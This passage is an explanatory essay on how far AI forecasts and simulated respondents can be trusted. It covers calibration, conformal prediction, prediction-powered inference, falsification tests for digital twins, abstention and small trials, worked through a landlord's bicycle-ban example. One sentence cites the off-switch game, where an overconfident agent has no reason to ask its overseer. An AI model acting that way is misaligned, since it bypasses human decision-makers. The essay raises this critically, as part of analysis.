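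A score also needs something to compare it with. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of a certain group that smokes. On personality questions, the models' estimates were closer to the truth than a constant guess of 50% in 89% of cases. On questions from an American health survey, they were closer in only 61%. The median estimate on the health questions was 18%, while the median true figure was 40%.

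A landlord should compare the agent's forecasts with the best simple rule he has, such as the average objection rate for similar notices, because a guess of 50% is easy to beat. If he wants to compare the agent with a person, both must forecast the same cases before either knows the results.

### Conformal prediction

A method called conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate how wide a forecast's range should be. Suppose the agent has forecast the number of objections to 19 earlier notices. The landlord lists the agent's errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and the 18th is 14 objections. If the agent now forecasts 24 objections, its 90% range is 10 to 38, or 14 either side.

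The method assumes that the new notice is like the earlier ones, in that the 20 cases were equally likely to come in any order. Statisticians call this exchangeability. If it holds, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 14. This reasoning works however bad the agent's model is, because a worse model gets a wider range.

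Hobor and colleagues tested AI models on ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The researchers then used 30% of each model's answers to calculate how much to widen its ranges, and checked the widened ranges on the rest. In most cases, these contained the truth close to 95% of the time. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better without the correction.

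*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) states that the guarantee is marginal, which means that it holds on average over all cases. It can therefore hold even if the ranges are always wrong for one kind of case. If 90% of notices are about repairs and 10% are about bans, ranges that are always right about repairs and always wrong about bans will still be right 90% of the time.

Choosing the best of many drafts also breaks the assumption. Because of the optimizer's curse, a range based on errors on ordinary notices would be too narrow. The landlord should instead use the agent's errors on notices it picked the same way. He also needs enough of them, since with four earlier notices, even the largest past error gives only an 80% range.

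### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

If the landlord can get some real answers before he decides, he can use them to correct the predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. To estimate an average, they take a model's predictions for *N* people and subtract its average error among *n* people whose answers they know:

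$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

Here *f* is the model's prediction, *Y* is a person's real answer, and *X* and *X̃* are the facts about the people in the two groups.

Suppose a property company wants to know how many of its 10,000 tenants would object to a bicycle ban. It asks 100 tenants, picked at random, and 18 object. An AI model had predicted the answers of 86 of these tenants correctly, but it predicted 28 objectors in total, which is 10 percentage points too high. The model predicts that 26% of the other 9,900 tenants will object, so subtracting the same 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

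| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 26% | ±0.9 points |
| 100 answers alone | 18% | ±7.5 points |
| Predictions corrected by the answers | 16% | ±7.1 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the predictions | 17% | ±5.8 points |

The predictions alone look by far the most precise, but their margin of error leaves out the model's bias. The last row uses a later version of the method, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). This version gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative, so with enough data a bad model doesn't make the estimate worse.

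How much the predictions help depends on their correlation *r* with people's answers. With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, *n* human answers are as informative as *n*/(1 − *r*²) would be without predictions. The correlation in the example is about 0.64, so the 100 answers are as informative as almost 170. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, they would be as informative as 104. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as adding 1,275 more human decisions.

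The method can also estimate treatment effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows how to combine predictions for everyone in a randomised experiment with real outcomes for only some of them, without biasing the estimated effect. The predictions may add little if the researchers already have good data. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that, on one technology platform, predictions based on users' past activity were hardly more useful than the users' earlier values of the outcome.

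All of this requires that the people who answer are a random sample of the people the company cares about, or that the company can correct for the difference. The method also corrects only an average, so the company still wouldn't know which tenants will object.

### Tests a digital twin can fail but not pass

Records of what people did can show that a simulation is wrong, but usually can't show that it is right. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) proves this for digital twins in the broader engineering sense, meaning simulations of how a real process responds to different actions.

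Suppose 100 landlords have introduced bicycle bans. Seventy explained the ban in person, and seven of those faced a revolt. If all 100 had explained it, there would have been between 7 and 37 revolts, since we don't know what would have happened in the other 30 buildings. Leaving chance aside, a twin that predicts 50 revolts is wrong, but a prediction of either 10 or 35 could be right.

We can't conclude that the twin that predicts 10 is better just because 10% of the landlords who explained the ban faced a revolt. Landlords may have explained it in person only where they were already on good terms with the tenants, and more records of the same kind wouldn't rule this out. This problem is called confounding, in which something missing from the records affects both what people did and how it turned out.

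Cornish and colleagues used bounds like these to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulation of the human body, against hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The simulation failed for ten quantities. For example, it underestimated skin temperature and overestimated blood glucose. Comparing its output directly with the records would have been misleading, because one output that failed the test was closer to the records than another that didn't fail.

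The property company can remove the confounding by tossing a coin to decide which landlords explain the ban. It can then compare the twin's predictions with the results for each group. A good match would be evidence that the twin's predictions are reliable, at least for this ban and tenants like these. Cornish and colleagues' test also assumes that conditions don't change between the test and when the twin is used.

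### Abstaining, trying and asking

If the agent's range for the chance of a revolt runs from 5% to 25%, it includes the threshold of 1 in 7 (about 14%), so the forecast can't settle the decision. The agent could then make no recommendation and hand the question to the landlord. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) calls this outcome Walk Away, one of three possible outcomes of checking simulated consumers, along with Trust and Correct.

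A system can look more accurate than it is if it skips hard questions. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable estimate for 21.5% of questions on its lowest reasoning setting, and its typical error on the rest was 16%. On its highest setting it answered every question, and its typical error was 21%. Hobor and colleagues think the questions it answered on the low setting were easier. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore compare them on the same questions.

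An agent can abstain sensibly only if it knows when it is unsure, and the off-switch game showed why an overconfident agent has no reason to ask. Simulated people also express too little uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, real people chose it 16% of the time and simulated people 4%.

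Abstaining also loses the benefit of a notice that would have gone well, so a small trial is often better. Suppose the building has 20 staircases and the landlord sends the notice to one of them first. A revolt there means a loss of 3 instead of 60. If the staircase revolts exactly when the whole building would, he can drop the ban in time. With a 20% chance of a revolt, the trial is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, whereas sending the notice to everyone at once is worth −4. The trial is better than abstaining as long as the chance of a revolt is below 77%, compared with 14% for sending the notice to everyone at once.

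Real trials are less informative than this. If the trial detects only half of the revolts, the plan is worth 1.7. A trial can also spread beyond the tenants it was meant for, because tenants on different staircases talk to each other. Withdrawing a notice does not undo the annoyance it caused. Trials work best when the action is easy to undo and reactions appear quickly.

The landlord can also ask the tenants what they would do, though this assumes that they know and are willing to say. People often don't do what they intend to, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a simulation matching people's survey answers could therefore fail to predict their behaviour. Asking about the ban may also start the argument the landlord hoped to avoid.

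Still, a landlord who asks his tenants can learn things that no forecast would reveal, such as that most of the bicycles belong to one family who would happily use the cellar if it had a ramp. Tenants may also resent a landlord who simulated them when he could have knocked on their doors, even if the simulation was right. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but regards asking real people about their views as part of the point of polling.

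### May simulated answers replace human ones?

Researchers argued about this throughout 2026. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions under which a researcher could simply use a model's answers in place of people's:

1. There must be no leakage, so the model's training data must not include the situations that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.
2. The model's errors must not distort the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate. Small errors can do this, as when two fairly accurate forecasts give the wrong treatment effect.

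High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%, and the estimate's 95% ranges contained the truth only about 40% of the time. They conclude that replacing human responses with untested simulations is unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, and that researchers who were confident of the second condition wouldn't need the simulation.

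That last point is slightly overstated, because a researcher could define a large set of situations, test the model against people on a random sample of them, and use the results to estimate its accuracy on the rest. Hullman and colleagues describe one study that did this for predictive accuracy. The property company could do something similar with 500 possible notices if it listed them all before choosing which to test.

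*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* supports replacing human averages with a model's estimates only after researchers have corrected those estimates with human data and shown that the remaining difference is smaller than a margin they set in advance. It doesn't extend this to simulations of individuals. Both sides therefore want human data first, and they differ mainly over how broadly the results of a successful test apply.

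Survey researchers have not agreed on when, if ever, simulated answers can stand in for human ones, according to a report by Rothschild and colleagues for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Rothschild and colleagues are most comfortable with using simulated people to find faults in a questionnaire before real people see it. They consider it riskier to fill gaps in real data with simulated answers, and riskiest to use no human respondents at all.

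Simulations can mislead even when researchers use them only to look for promising ideas. Cui and colleagues' simulations produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, depending on the model. A researcher relying on such a simulation would pursue many ideas that don't work. That is tolerable if an inexpensive human study follows, but a landlord deciding whether to risk a rent strike needs some answers from real tenants.

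### Compared with what?

The best argument for trusting AI forecasts is that people are also bad at forecasting each other. A landlord who rejects an AI's forecast still has to decide, and he will probably go by his own hunch. If his hunches are typically off by 20 percentage points and the AI's forecasts by 12, rejecting the AI as unreliable makes his decisions worse.

Some evidence supports this view, since GPT-4 predicted the effects in Ashokkumar and colleagues' 70 experiments about as well as a pooled group of people did. A landlord also seldom writes down his hunches, so nobody can score or correct them, whereas an agent can record a probability for every notice it sends.

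Few researchers have compared language models' forecasts with people's forecasts. Hullman and colleagues report that, of 53 studies in a 2025 review that compared language models with human subjects, only one tested the models' predictions for new situations against people's predictions. That study was an earlier version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' study. The people in it were forecasting strangers' survey answers, and a landlord who has known his tenants for ten years might do much better at forecasting their reactions. He could also ask the tenants or run a trial.

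The main reply to the argument is that many AI forecasts can be wrong at the same time. Suppose each of the company's 50 buildings has a 10% chance of a revolt because someone misjudged the tenants. If 50 landlords make independent mistakes, the company should expect about five revolts, and the chance of more than ten is about 1%. If all 50 rely on one model whose mistakes are the same everywhere, the expected number is still five, but there is a 10% chance of 50 revolts, which might bankrupt the company.

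Models can make mistakes that affect nearly everyone they simulate. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) describes a poll in which 98% of simulated Americans said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans.

Using several models may make a forecast more reliable. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), two models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is and Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate, so their errors were at least partly different. But the comparison covered only some of the questions, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

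People also share mistakes. Polls by many firms overestimated the Democrats in 2024, and landlords may have the same prejudices about students. Once someone notices a shared mistake in a model, it is also easier to correct, because one fix applies to every building.

The evidence for a widely used model should therefore be strong enough to match the combined stakes of all the decisions that depend on it. The company can reduce the risk by sending the notice to five buildings first, where a shared mistake would probably show up. Fifty separate landlords using the same model can't do this as easily, because none of them knows what the others are about to send.
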